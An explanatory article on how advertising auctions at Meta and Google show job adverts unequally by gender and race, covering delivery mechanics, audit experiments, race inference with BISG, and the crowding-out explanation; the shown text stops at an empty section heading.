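# How advertising platforms show job adverts unequally by gender and race

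## What happens between placing a job advert and someone seeing it?

Online job advertising is the paid placement of vacancies on social networks, search engines and other websites. An employer writes the advert, specifies who may see it and sets a budget. The platform then chooses which of those people see it, one viewing at a time. This choice can split the audience by gender or race even when the employer has opened the advert to everyone. Since the late 2010s, researchers and regulators have argued with the platforms over why this happens and who should be held responsible.

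*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which the researchers bought Facebook adverts for several kinds of work, gave each the same target audience and asked Facebook for clicks. The people who saw adverts for lumber jobs were 90% men and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% women, and the audience for taxi company adverts was 75% Black. These were the most lopsided results from a small set of adverts that the researchers had made themselves, but real employers' adverts have had similar results. Rao and Korolova (2023) cite a North Carolina truck-driving advert whose audience was only 5% female, an example from a legal charge that the group Real Women in Trucking brought against Meta, Facebook's owner. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a real employer's choices or Meta's produced an advert's audience, because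 Meta's public library of adverts did not list the targeting of job adverts. Ali and colleagues had set the targeting themselves, so they knew that it was open.

### Targeting and delivery

The employer does almost all its work before the advert runs. It supplies the creative (the picture, headline and text) and a link for people who click. It sets a budget, dates and an objective, which is the result it wants the platform to maximise. It also chooses the targeting, the rules about who may see the advert. Job advertisers have fewer targeting options than a shoe shop does. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), they may not target by age or gender, and any area they target must have a radius of at least 15 miles.

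An advert's eligible audience is everyone the targeting allows to see it, and its actual audience is everyone who does see it. The actual audience is usually far smaller because the advertiser's budget is too small to reach everyone eligible. Ali and colleagues ran most of their adverts on $20 a day and typically stopped them after six hours, and many of those adverts had an eligible audience of about 220,000 people. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a page of its documentation for advertisers, uses $10 for 1,000 daily viewers as an example price. At that price, even the full $20 would buy only 2,000 viewers, less than 1% of the eligible audience. The platform chooses which eligible people see the advert, in a process called ad delivery.

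### The auction

Delivery starts when a person scrolling through Facebook or Instagram is about to reach a space that Meta fills with an advert. Meta's systems collect the adverts whose targeting covers that person. There can be tens of millions of these and the systems have only a moment to choose, so they narrow them down in stages. In an engineering post, Meta (2024) described Andromeda, a machine-learning system that cuts the tens of millions to a few thousand. Larger models then score the remaining adverts.

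Andromeda is the main change to this process since Meta published its long account of ad delivery in January 2023. The older system relied on many hand-written rules and could personalise its selection only a little. Meta says the new models have 10,000 times the capacity. A prediction about the individual now has more influence on whether a job advert enters the auction at all. If the early stage drops an advert for a particular woman, it never competes in the auction to reach her. Researchers who buy adverts and count the audience measure the combined effect of this early selection and the auction.

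Each surviving advert gets a score, its total value, and the highest score wins the slot. Rao and Korolova write the rule as an equation:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to produce that result. Ad quality is a score for the advert itself, which takes into account how often people hide or report it and faults such as sensational wording. Multiplying the bid by the rate gives the value of one showing to the employer. If a click is worth $1 and this person clicks 2% of the time, one showing is worth 2 cents. Meta's engineers sometimes combine the bid and the rate into one term. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023)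 gives the score as "advertiser bid" plus "quality bid", where the advertiser bid is already the money value of one showing.

Meta's models estimate the action rate from the person's past behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the advert and the time of day, among other things. Because the models use the advert's content, they can estimate different rates for a man and a woman before anyone has clicked on it. In 2019, according to Ali and colleagues, Facebook described the estimated action rate as how well an advert performs with users in general, and included the individual's likely interest under "ad quality and relevance". In 2023, Meta described the estimated action rate as including the individual's likelihood of acting. Under both descriptions, a prediction about the individual affects the advert's score.

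Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a warehouse job. Daniel and Maria are both eligible and equally suited to it. The platform predicts that Daniel has a 2% chance of clicking and Maria a 1% chance. Ad quality is zero, and the best rival advert scores 0.015 in both auctions.

| | Daniel | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $1 | $1 |
| Estimated action rate | 2% | 1% |
| Employer's total value | 0.020 | 0.010 |
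| Rival's total value | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Winner of the slot | the employer | the rival |

Daniel sees the job advert and Maria sees something else, though the employer never excluded her. Her estimated rate is half of Daniel's, but she has no chance of seeing the advert in this auction. Across many people, some women will see the advert and some men won't, because estimated rates also vary within each group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible, and 300 of the men but only 100 of the women have an estimated rate above the 1.5% needed to beat the rival. The audience is then 75% men, although half of the eligible people were women.

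The rival's score can also cause unequal delivery when the predictions are the same. If Daniel and Maria both have an estimated action rate of 2%, but a cosmetics company that badly wants to reach Maria scores 0.025 for her, the employer again reaches Daniel and loses Maria, because she costs more. Prices on these platforms do differ between groups. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) names three main causes of unequal delivery: predicted relevance, competition, and differences in how much groups engage with adverts. Relevance and engagement enter the formula through the estimated action rate, and competition enters through the rival's score.

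After Meta shows the advert, it records what the person did and uses that record in later predictions. Ali and colleagues describe platforms using this history to steer adverts towards people who responded and others like them. If Daniel clicks, his click is evidence for showing the advert to people like him. Maria had no chance to click, so the auction yields no evidence about her, and if the estimate for her was too low, it can stay too low.

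Meta has since added a correction for US job adverts, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which came out of a 2022 legal settlement over housing adverts. It first covered housing, and Corpus and Koenecke say it now covers employment and credit too. While an advert runs, the VRS compares its actual audience with the eligible one and adjusts the bid part of the score when the two diverge. The rest of the auction looks much the same: according to its June 2026 documentation, Meta still combines the bid and the probability of the desired result into an "effective bid".

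Google's auctions work in a similar way. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* says that the company ranks adverts on other companies' websites by bid, campaign goal and quality score. Adverts on its search engine are filtered first. Google's *The ad auction* explains that the system finds adverts whose keywords match what the person typed, then discards ineligible ones, such as those that target another country. Someone who never types anything like "warehouse jobs" is therefore unlikely to trigger an auction that includes adverts for those jobs.

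### Objectives, bids and budgets

Ali and colleagues sort Facebook's advertising objectives into three families. For "awareness", the platform looks for the most views; for "consideration", clicks and other engagement; and for "conversion", an action after the click, usually a sale or, for an employer, a completed application. The objective determines which action the estimated action rate predicts. If an employer wants views, the desired action is little more than being shown the advert, so in theory the formula has less basis for favouring Daniel over Maria. If the employer wants clicks or applications, the system looks for people who are likely to click or apply.

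Meta's current software has a setting called the "optimization goal", which Meta says it uses to decide which people get an advert. The campaign objective mostly supplies the default for this setting. How the employer pays is a separate setting with no direct effect on the effective bid, so an employer can pay per thousand views while Meta selects people by how likely they are to click. Someone who looks only at the invoice may not realise this.

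An employer does not have to set a bid. Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes an automatic option in which Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf, looking for the cheapest results and raising the bid as needed. An advertiser who wants more control can set a cost cap, which is a target for the average cost of a result that Meta tries to meet but does not guarantee, or a bid cap, which limits the bid in each auction. In the worked example, the employer must bid more than 75 cents per click to beat the rival for Daniel and more than $1.50 to beat it for Maria. With a bid cap of $1, the employer can never win Maria, however much of the budget is left. Automatic bidding could in principle reach her, but it seeks cheap clicks first, and Meta warns that costs rise as those run out. If the budget runs out along with the cheap clicks, Maria still does not see the job.

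An employer can set a daily budget or a total for the whole campaign. An employer running several sets of adverts can also let Meta divide the budget between them. According to Meta's *Advantage Campaign Budget*, Meta moves the money in real time to the sets with the best opportunities for results. If one set is designed to appeal to women and another to men, most of the budget could therefore go to whichever set brings cheaper clicks.

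Meta also spreads spending over time. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* explains that under standard pacing, the platform enters the advert in every relevant auction and adjusts the bid through the day so that the budget lasts. In the example, if pacing cut the employer's bid to 60 cents, its score for Daniel would fall to 0.012, and he too would see the rival's advert. With accelerated delivery, Meta enters the advert in every relevant auction at its full maximum bid, which risks using up the budget before evening. Men and women, and older and younger people, may use the platform at different hours, so the same advert can reach different people at noon than at midnight. For this reason, Ali and colleagues ran the adverts they were comparing at the same time. They placed them through Meta's programming interface, whereas a small employer might do so by hand, but Meta's *Bidding* page states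 that the auction works identically for both.

### Counting the audience

An impression is one showing of an advert, and reach is the number of different people who saw it. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. It is calculated from what people did, whereas the estimated action rate is a forecast made before the advert is shown.

Whether an advert's audience is even can depend on whether one counts impressions (the number of times the advert is shown) or reach (the number of people who see it). If 100 men see an advert once and 50 women see it twice, men and women account for 100 impressions each, but two-thirds of the people reached are men. Seeing a vacancy a second time is much less useful to a jobseeker than seeing it the first time. Ali and colleagues report reach, while the 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice counts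 impressions. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines that choice along with other weaknesses in the settlement's terms.

Delivery skew is a difference in gender, race or age make-up between the audiences of two adverts placed in the same way, or between the people who see an advert and the people eligible to see it. As an example of the first kind, men made up 90% of the audience for the lumber advert and 15% of the audience for the cashier advert, a gap of 75 percentage points. Both adverts had the same eligible audience, so something in delivery caused the gap, whatever the share of men in it.

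An even split between women and men is often the wrong baseline for comparing an advert's actual audience with its eligible one. The eligible audience may not be half women, and even if it is, women and men may not spend equal time on the platform. Meta addresses this by counting the eligible audience's recent advert impressions instead of its accounts. For example, if 1,000 eligible men each see 40 adverts a day and 1,000 eligible women each see 60, women receive 60% of the impressions, so their eligible share is 60%. A job advert shown equally to women and men would be ten percentage points below that share for women, and Meta would have to move a tenth of the advert's showings from men to women to correct it.

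Rao and Korolova object to this yardstick because an employer can still use tools such as uploaded contact lists to build a lopsided eligible audience, and delivery that matches that audience perfectly will be just as lopsided.

Sometimes the right benchmark for an advert's audience comes from outside the platform. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google Search adverts to promote advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency wanted the audience to match the state's population, half men and half women, but the adverts consistently skewed towards men. If it had used existing business owners as the benchmark, the target for women would have been about 39%, the share of US businesses that women owned in 2023. The adverts would then have looked fairer while helping to preserve the gap that the agency meant to close. Google had no gender label for some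 of the people who saw the adverts, so percentages of men and women leave them out. Corpus and Koenecke note that people without a label are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

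## How unevenly are job adverts shown, and how do outsiders measure it?

Outsiders cannot observe an advert auction directly, but they can run tests that differ in one respect and compare who sees which adverts. Some researchers have simulated the people who see adverts. Others have bought adverts and used the platform's reports to work out who saw them.

### Simulated jobseekers on Google

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) used simulated viewers. A program called AdFisher ran 1,000 automated web browsers, each of which looked to Google like a separate user. On Google's settings page, it set the gender of half the browsers to female and half to male. It then sent them all to 100 popular employment websites, so that they resembled job seekers, and recorded the adverts that Google placed for them on the *Times of India* website. In May 2014, Google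 showed a pair of adverts for a coaching service, which promised executive jobs paying "$200k+", 1,852 times to the male browsers and 318 times to the female ones. The gap was widespread, with 402 of the 500 male browsers seeing the more common of the two adverts, compared with 60 of the 500 female browsers.

The gap was hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated the test in July, Google showed the coaching adverts only 48 times, all to male browsers, which was too few for a statistically reliable difference. Two variations on the test that month were also inconclusive. The finding therefore concerns one advertiser in one month, which was selling coaching, not filling a vacancy.

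Datta and colleagues also could not establish what caused the gap, because a simulated browser records the same adverts whatever the cause. The coaching company may have told Google to target men, Google's system may have directed the adverts to men without that instruction, or other advertisers may have outbid the company to reach women.

### Eleven jobs, one audience

The lumber, cashier and taxi results come from a larger experiment, in which Ali and colleagues wrote adverts for eleven kinds of work: lumberjack, taxi driver, janitor, secretary, supermarket clerk, restaurant cashier, preschool teacher, nurse, doctor, lawyer and AI developer. Each job had its own headline and text, and a link to matching listings on a real job site. Each also had five versions, with stock photographs showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. The researchers ran all 55 adverts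 for the same 24 hours, with the same eligible audience and bidding strategy, and had Facebook optimise them all for clicks.

The audience for the janitor adverts was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black, while the audience for the lumber adverts was about 90% men and 72% white. The two audiences differed by more than 55 percentage points by gender and more than 45 by race.

Running the adverts together also shows that rivals' bids alone can't explain the differences between their audiences. Higher bids for women can push an advert towards men, and a separate test in the same paper found that identical adverts reached a higher share of men when the budget was low. But a woman who was eligible to see the lumberjack advert was equally eligible to see the taxi advert, at the same hour and with the same rivals bidding for her. If Facebook had ignored the adverts' content, high prices for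 women would have pushed all eleven audiences towards men by roughly the same amount. The audiences actually ranged from 90% men to 85% women, so Facebook's system must have been using the content.

Competition may still have shifted all eleven audiences in the same direction, but comparing the adverts with each other cannot reveal this because the shift cancels out. The comparison also doesn't show why the content mattered. Facebook's models may have correctly predicted who would click, or they may have relied on a crude association between lumber and men. A later audit of Facebook and LinkedIn addressed part of this question by comparing jobs that need the same qualifications.

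### Using regions to measure race

Facebook's reports to advertisers broke an audience down by gender, age and location. The gender figures came from what users had put on their profiles, and at most 1% of viewers had no gender listed. The reports did not cover race, so Ali and colleagues made location stand in for it. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which give the names, addresses and self-reported race of about 7.6 million people. They also relied on the fact that Facebook reported delivery by television market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. The method had four steps:

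1. They divided the state's largest television markets into two sets. One contained Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington, and the other contained Charlotte, Greensboro and two more markets.
2. They took only white voters from the Raleigh set, about 900,000 people, and only Black voters from the Charlotte set, about 892,000 people.
3. They uploaded the combined list to Facebook as the target audience for every job advert.
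4. When Facebook reported that an advert had reached people in Raleigh–Durham, they counted those people as white. They counted people reached in Charlotte as Black.

About 10% of the audience was outside the chosen markets, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not assign these people a race. That share was similar for every advert, so it should not have skewed comparisons between jobs. Facebook also did not report how many of the uploaded voters it had matched to accounts. If it had matched more white voters than Black voters, even a neutrally delivered advert would have had an uneven audience, so Ali and colleagues compare only adverts that ran together.

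A harder problem is that race and region coincide completely in this list. If Facebook's system predicted, for any reason, that taxi adverts would do better in Charlotte than in Raleigh, those adverts would have appeared to favour Black people. The researchers guarded against this in their housing tests by running each advert twice, once with white voters from Raleigh and Black voters from Charlotte and once the other way round, so that a purely regional preference would cancel out. The audiences still ranged from 51% to 72% Black. They did not make this swap for the job adverts, so the racial figures for jobs are less reliable than the gender figures. At Facebook's request, they label the racial shares as estimates.

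### Is the gap larger than chance?

Two audiences will differ a little even if the platform treats both adverts identically. To find out whether a gap is too large to be chance, Ali and colleagues use a standard test for comparing two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of one group, such as Black people, in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and p is the group's share of both audiences combined. The denominator is the size of gap that chance typically produces, so Z is the observed gap divided by that typical gap.

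Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, provide a simulated pair of adverts with complete counts. Both adverts are open to 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people. The simulated platform delivers one of them neutrally, and 975 people of each race see it. For the other, the platform cuts Black people's chance of seeing the advert by 13% and raises white people's chance by 13%, so 848 Black and 1,102 white people see it. The test then goes as follows:

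- The Black share is 50% for the neutral advert and 848 / 1,950 = 43.5% for the skewed one, a gap of 0.065.
- The Black share of both audiences combined is 1,823 / 3,900 = 0.467.
- The gap that chance typically produces is √(0.467 × 0.533 × (1/1,950 + 1/1,950)) = 0.016.
- Z is therefore 0.065 / 0.016, or about 4.1.

Ali and colleagues treat a gap as real if Z is at least 2.576, a level that chance alone would reach about once in 100 tests. The simulated gap easily exceeds this threshold, but Z depends heavily on the number of viewers. If each advert had reached a tenth as many people with the same shares, Z would have been about 1.3, and the auditor could not have ruled out chance. With 100,000 viewers per advert, even a gap of one percentage point would exceed the threshold. Z can therefore show whether there is a difference, but judging whether it is big enough to matter requires looking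 at the size of the gap.

Comparing each of eleven jobs with every other takes 55 tests, and at least one could well show a difference by chance. Ali and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons with a significance threshold 55 times stricter. Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant, for both gender and race.

The formula also assumes that viewers are drawn independently, which may not be true in practice, because one person's click can lead the platform to show the advert to similar people. Datta and colleagues avoided this assumption by shuffling the "male" and "female" labels among their browsers a million times and checking how often a random labelling separated the adverts as well as the true one did. For Ali and colleagues' most extreme pairs of jobs, the gaps are far too large for a modest error in the formula to explain.

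### When auditors have to guess race

Only a few US states record race in their public voter files. Elsewhere, auditors can infer it from people's names and addresses, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, and the auditor might then label people as Black if their probability of being Black is above 50%.

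Imana and colleagues tried BISG on a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters whose recorded race they could check. Of the people BISG labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to another group. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to another group.

Suppose an auditor uses these labels to build the audience of 30,000 in the example above, believing that half of the people are Black and half are white. The list actually contains 9,621 Black people and 19,460 white people, and the rest belong to neither group. The platform treats the two adverts exactly as before.

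| | Auditor knows everyone's race | Auditor relies on inferred race | True race of viewers on the inferred list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white viewers of the skewed advert | 848 and 1,102 | 976 and 1,065 | 544 and 1,429 |
| Black share, skewed advert | 43.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Black share, neutral advert | 50% | 50% | 33.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 6.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Z | 4.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

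With inferred race, the gap shrinks to about a third of its true size, and Z falls below even the looser threshold of 1.64 that Imana and colleagues use. The auditor would report no significant skew, although the platform is just as biased as before. Of the 976 viewers the auditor counts as Black, 521 are white. Because white people are more likely to be shown the advert, these viewers inflate the "Black" total, while Black people labelled white lower the "white" total.

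Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, this kind of error always shrinks a real gap and never creates one where the platform is neutral. An audit with inferred race that finds skew is therefore more trustworthy than one that finds none. The proof assumes that the platform's bias follows people's true race, so it does not cover a platform whose bias is linked to the same surnames and neighbourhoods that cause the auditor's errors.

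Auditors can reduce the effect of these errors by using larger audiences. In the simulations, with 10,000 people on the list, the errors hid biases that cut Black people's chances by roughly 10% to 25%. With 60,000 people, they hid only cuts of about 3% to 10%. Auditors can also label only people whose race BISG estimates with more certainty, but this excludes many people whose names are not strongly associated with one race.

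Imana and colleagues also propose a correction. The auditor takes BISG's error rates from a place where true race is on record, then combines them with the platform's reported totals to estimate how strongly the platform favoured one group and how many viewers of each race there were. In the example, this recovers the true figures of 544 and 1,429, and Z returns to 3.7. The correction uses average error rates and ignores the uncertainty in them, and Imana and colleagues tested it only on simulated adverts. Meta also uses BISG, with the same 50% cut-off, to measure race in the VRS, and Imana and colleagues write that it is unclear whether Meta allows for the errors.

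### Real vacancies outside the United States

The campaign group Global Witness became interested in the subject through Facebook's own recruitment. In April 2019, it found that only 3% of the people who had seen an advert for jobs at Facebook were 55 or older, though nearly 20% of the company's UK users were in that age group. Targeting, delivery or both could have caused this gap. The group later placed its own adverts so that it controlled the targeting. According to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*, the four UK adverts linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed, and the only restriction was that viewers had to be adults in the UK.

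Global Witness then extended the test to France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. The French and Dutch adverts ran over two-day periods between February and April, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct. Ekklesia, a British news and comment site, published the Dutch figures and the results for all six countries together.

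| Job | Where the advert ran | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | UK | 95% women |
| Pilot | UK | 75% men |
| Psychologist | UK | 77% women |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men |
| Mechanic | All six countries | 91% men |
| Preschool teacher | All six countries | 79% women |

In the UK, men's share of the audience was 91 percentage points higher for the mechanic job than for the nursery job. That gap would be statistically significant with only 100 viewers per advert. The results for the pilot and psychologist adverts were less skewed, but both professions need long training, so uneven delivery isn't confined to manual work and childcare. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later accepted the tests as grounds to presume indirect discrimination, according to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

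Global Witness went further in its 2023 report, with a concern quoted in HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* that the algorithm is "not just replicating, but exacerbating the biases we see in society". The audience figures alone don't show whether it is exacerbating them, because that depends on whether the audiences are more lopsided than the existing workforce. If 95% of nursery nurses were already women, an audience of 95% women would only reproduce the existing imbalance. Facebook did not dispute the UK numbers in its reply. It said that its system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in" and that it was reviewing the findings.

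Other European tests had similar results. A team of journalists bought job adverts in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that one of their adverts for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women on Facebook, an audience of 93% men. Facebook showed the team's childcare adverts almost exclusively to women. The journalists also ran adverts on Google, where the effect was visible but possibly smaller, according to Journalismfund.eu's *Automated discrimination*.

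### From seeing an advert to getting the job

All of these studies count who saw an advert, not who applied or got the job. A woman who never saw the mechanic advert on Facebook could still have found the vacancy on Indeed, the site the advert linked to. Missing the advert matters more if the employer advertises only on Facebook, or if the people who miss it were not actively looking for work. Unequal audiences need not lead to equally unequal hiring, and measuring the effect on hiring would require data from employers as well as from the platform.

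The 2019 figures also predate the VRS, which Meta extended to job adverts in 2023, and the later Andromeda models. The VRS should make a lumber advert's audience less lopsided today, but more powerful predictions could make it more lopsided. Ali and colleagues' results cannot show which effect is larger. Global Witness ran its adverts outside the United States, Imana and colleagues (2025) used simulated adverts, and Corpus and Koenecke (2026) studied Google adverts for business support, not for vacancies, so their results cannot show this either. Repeating the eleven-job experiment on today's Facebook would answer the question directly and would not be expensive, since the whole 2019 study, with its hundreds of adverts, cost a little over $8,500.

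The larger gap in the evidence concerns race. The North Carolina method covers only Black and white registered voters, and the European tests reported their results by gender. Journalismfund.eu raises the possibility that platforms also skew job adverts by race in Europe, but a test would need a European substitute for the voter records. Outside auditors also need the platform to let them advertise. After the journalists sent Google questions, the company did not comment but disabled their advertising account.

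## Are women shown fewer job adverts because they cost more to reach?

Datta and colleagues could not tell whether the coaching adverts went mostly to men because other advertisers had outbid the coaching company for women. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, looked for the same effect on Facebook and concluded that competition from other advertisers was the most likely reason a careers advert reached more men than women. If they are right, a job advert can miss women even when the employer wants to reach them and the platform's models treat them the same as men.

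### One advert in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website that gives information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In 2016 they ran one advert for it on Facebook in 191 countries, with a separate campaign for each. The advert had the text "Information about STEM careers" next to a picture representing those fields, and did not promote a particular vacancy. Every campaign was open to men and women over 18.

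The website offered at most $0.20 per click. At the end of each day, it paused any campaign that had reached more than 5,000 people. If a campaign had not reached that many after a week, the website raised its bid to at most $0.60. It raised bids in 29 countries, mostly richer ones such as the United Kingdom, the United States and Switzerland, where adverts cost more.

Facebook showed the advert about 4.5 million times, and 56% of those impressions went to men.

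| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Women's share | Click-through rate, men | Click-through rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 47% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 43% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 41% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 42% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 46% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
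| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 44% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Men received more impressions than women in every age group. The gap was widest between 25 and 54, when people are most likely to be building a career.

Impressions understate the gap, because a woman who saw the advert tended to see it more often than a man did. Lambrecht and Tucker estimate that, after allowing for differences between countries, the advert reached about 228 fewer women than men per age group per country. This is a large difference, since the average group contained 616 people. Among people aged 25 to 34, the difference was about 400.

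### Clicks, time on Facebook and local inequality

Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, at an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, so these rates gave a system optimising for clicks no reason to favour men. Lambrecht and Tucker also showed the advert to 152 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked how likely they would be to click on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the men averaged 2.05 and the women 2.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

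Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook might be trying to collect equal numbers of clicks from each group, which would require showing the advert to fewer women. They rejected this because clicks varied widely between age groups, although the totals for men and women were close, at 3,570 and 3,507. They know of no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

A shortage of women on Facebook does not explain why fewer women saw the advert in the United States. Women made up 54% of users there, and Facebook's audience tool counted 33 million women interested in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men. Worldwide, women were 59% of active users.

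The worldwide evidence is less convincing, because men held 56% of Facebook profiles and also received 56% of the advert's impressions. Lambrecht and Tucker's argument therefore depends on women's greater activity making up for their smaller number of accounts. Worldwide totals are also unreliable for this test because the website paused each campaign soon after 5,000 views, so a small country where few women use Facebook could influence the result as much as the United States did.

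Facebook's system might also have learned from earlier adverts that people in some countries direct job information towards men. If so, the gap between the numbers of men and women reached should have been wider in less equal countries. Lambrecht and Tucker checked this using World Bank figures on women's participation in the workforce, girls' schooling, legal and institutional equality, and national income. The gap did not differ significantly between countries above and below the median on any of these measures.

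This check has two weaknesses. The equality index covered only 42 countries, and Lambrecht and Tucker counted every country with missing data as not above the median, which would make a real difference harder to detect. The results for impressions were also less consistent than those for reach. The gap was smaller in countries where more girls attend secondary school, as the local-inequality explanation predicts, but larger in countries where more women work, the opposite of what it predicts.

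### Crowding out

Lambrecht and Tucker's own explanation is that other advertisers crowd employers out by bidding more to reach women. Retailers may legally aim their adverts at women alone, and many do. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), their bids raise the price of winning auctions to show adverts to women. An employer that bids the same amount for everyone then wins fewer of those auctions.

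A made-up auction illustrates the size of the effect. A rival bids 1, 2 or 3 for a man and 2, 3 or 4 for a woman, with each figure equally likely. The employer bids 2.5 for everyone, and men and women are equally likely to respond to its advert. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. This is called a second-price auction, and Google's system is based on it, according to *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (2019).

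| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rival bids | 1, 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Rival bids that the employer beats | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Share of auctions the employer wins | two thirds | one third |
| Viewers, if 300 of each are eligible | 200 | 100 |
| Average rival bid | 2 | 3 |
| Average price the employer pays | 1.5 | 2 |

The audience is 67% male, even though the employer's bid and the platform's predictions are the same for both groups. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) finds the same pattern in a fuller model of second-price auctions. In one of its cases, an occupation's workforce is half men and half women, but women cost more to reach. An advertiser that bids equally for both reaches mostly men, and the imbalance is worst when the budget is small.

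To find out whether women cost more to reach, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each age group and gender in each country. The average recommended bid was $0.45, and it was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Most of that premium came from women aged 25 to 44. It was about 12 cents for ages 25 to 34 and about 10 cents for ages 35 to 44, compared with about 1 cent for ages 18 to 24.

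The extra cost of reaching women fits their share of the advert's impressions fairly well. Their share was highest at ages 18 to 24, where they cost only a little more to reach than men. The match is weaker at older ages. Women aged 55 and over cost about 8 cents more than men, but their share of impressions was higher than that of women aged 45 to 54, who cost only about 3 cents more.

Women may cost more to reach because shops profit more from advertising to them. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also obtained data from a retailer of household and fashion goods that had run identical adverts aimed separately at men and women. Among people who clicked, women were more likely to add something to their cart, and the difference was largest among younger people. Such a retailer could profitably pay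 more for a woman's click than for a man's. However, the data cover only one retailer and record items added to carts, not purchases, and Lambrecht and Tucker did not know whether the retailer's products appealed more to women.

Gary Becker argued that competition tends to limit discrimination in hiring, because an employer that does not discriminate can hire members of the excluded group more cheaply. Crowding out in advert auctions reverses this argument, because the group that misses out costs more to reach, and an employer that wants to save money has no reason to seek it out. Publishing the platform's code would not expose the problem. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that an inspector would find a system designed to keep advertisers' costs low, with nothing to indicate that the adverts' audience would be mostly men.

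### Why the price of a click hardly differed

The prices the website paid seem to contradict this explanation. Its average cost per click was $0.12086 for men and $0.12087 for women. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports Tucker's comment that such tiny differences can add up, but over all 3,507 clicks from women the difference is less than 4 cents.

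Lambrecht and Tucker give a better answer, which is that the bills cover only the auctions the website won. Its maximum bid was the same for men and women, so if women cost more, it would have lost more auctions for them, and lost auctions don't affect the average price. In the toy auction, rivals bid 1 more for women on average, but the prices the employer pays differ by only 0.5, because it never wins the auctions in which women cost 3 or 4. If the cheapest rival bid for a woman were 1.5 instead of 2, the employer would pay an average of 1.5 for both groups, and the audience would still be 67% male. The website probably lost many auctions, since its usual bid of $0.20 was less than half the average recommended bid.

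At the same price per click, impressions to women also cost more than impressions to men, because women clicked more often. At the average click-through rates, 1,000 impressions produced 1.31 clicks from men and 1.67 from women. At 12 cents a click, the website paid about 16 cents for 1,000 impressions to men and 20 cents for 1,000 to women, about a quarter more.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the website's figures would look the same if Facebook's predictions had been biased against women. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women have a 0.1% chance of clicking, and the rest have a 0.2% chance. At a bid of 20 cents a click, 1,000 impressions are worth 20 cents for the less interested half and 40 cents for the more interested half. Two different situations then lead to the same result:

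- **Women cost more.** Suppose 1,000 impressions cost 15 cents for men and 30 cents for women. The website reaches all of the men but only the more interested women.
- **The platform underestimates women.** Suppose 1,000 impressions cost 15 cents for everyone, but the platform wrongly halves its estimates for women. Impressions to women then appear to be worth only 10 or 20 cents, so the website again reaches all of the men and only the more interested women.

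In both situations, two thirds of the audience are men, and the click-through rate is 0.15% for men and 0.2% for women, even though the two groups are equally interested. Women's higher click-through rate is therefore good evidence that the advert had to meet a higher threshold to be shown to them, but we cannot tell from it whether the cause was the price of reaching women or the platform's predictions about them. Separating the two requires another measure of price, and Lambrecht and Tucker use Facebook's recommended bids. These are advice, calculated by a method Facebook did not publish, and not prices that anyone paid. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore call their evidence for crowding out suggestive, not conclusive, and say they cannot tell how far the algorithm itself may be biased.

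### Google, Instagram and Twitter

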